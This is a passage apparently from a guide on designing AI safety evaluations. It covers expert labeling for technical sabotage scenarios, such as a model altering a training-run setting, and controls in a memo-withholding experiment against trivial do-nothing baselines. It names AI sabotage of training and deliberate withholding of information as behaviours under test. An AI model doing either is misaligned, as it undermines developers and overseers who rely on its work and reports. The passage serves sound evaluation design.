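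Some scenarios are too technical for most readers to judge. For example, perhaps only a few engineers can tell whether a target could really sabotage a training run by changing one setting. Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant of their test for cases with a single expert. The expert labels a small sample, and the tester checks whether the model matches the expert better than non-experts do. They warn that a model can look good merely because the non-experts are weak. For a safety test, it is probably more useful to measure directly how often the model misses faults the expert finds.

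The readers in *Tampered ML* faced a similar difficulty, and its designers chose some of the papers to suit the readers' expertise. This makes the individual judgments more reliable, but those papers may not be typical of the rest. Designers who do the same should not apply the inspection limits to scenarios outside their readers' fields.

Designers can also divide the work among an engineer who checks the training setup, ordinary readers who judge whether the message about it sounds hostile, and a program that confirms the target has the access it needs. Even a trivial program can expose serious faults. Caban cites a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking benchmark. In the memo experiment, an assistant that did nothing would appear to withhold every memo in both versions. The designers should therefore include memos the target has no reason to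 withhold, such as ones about parking or holidays, and measure how often it fails to send them.
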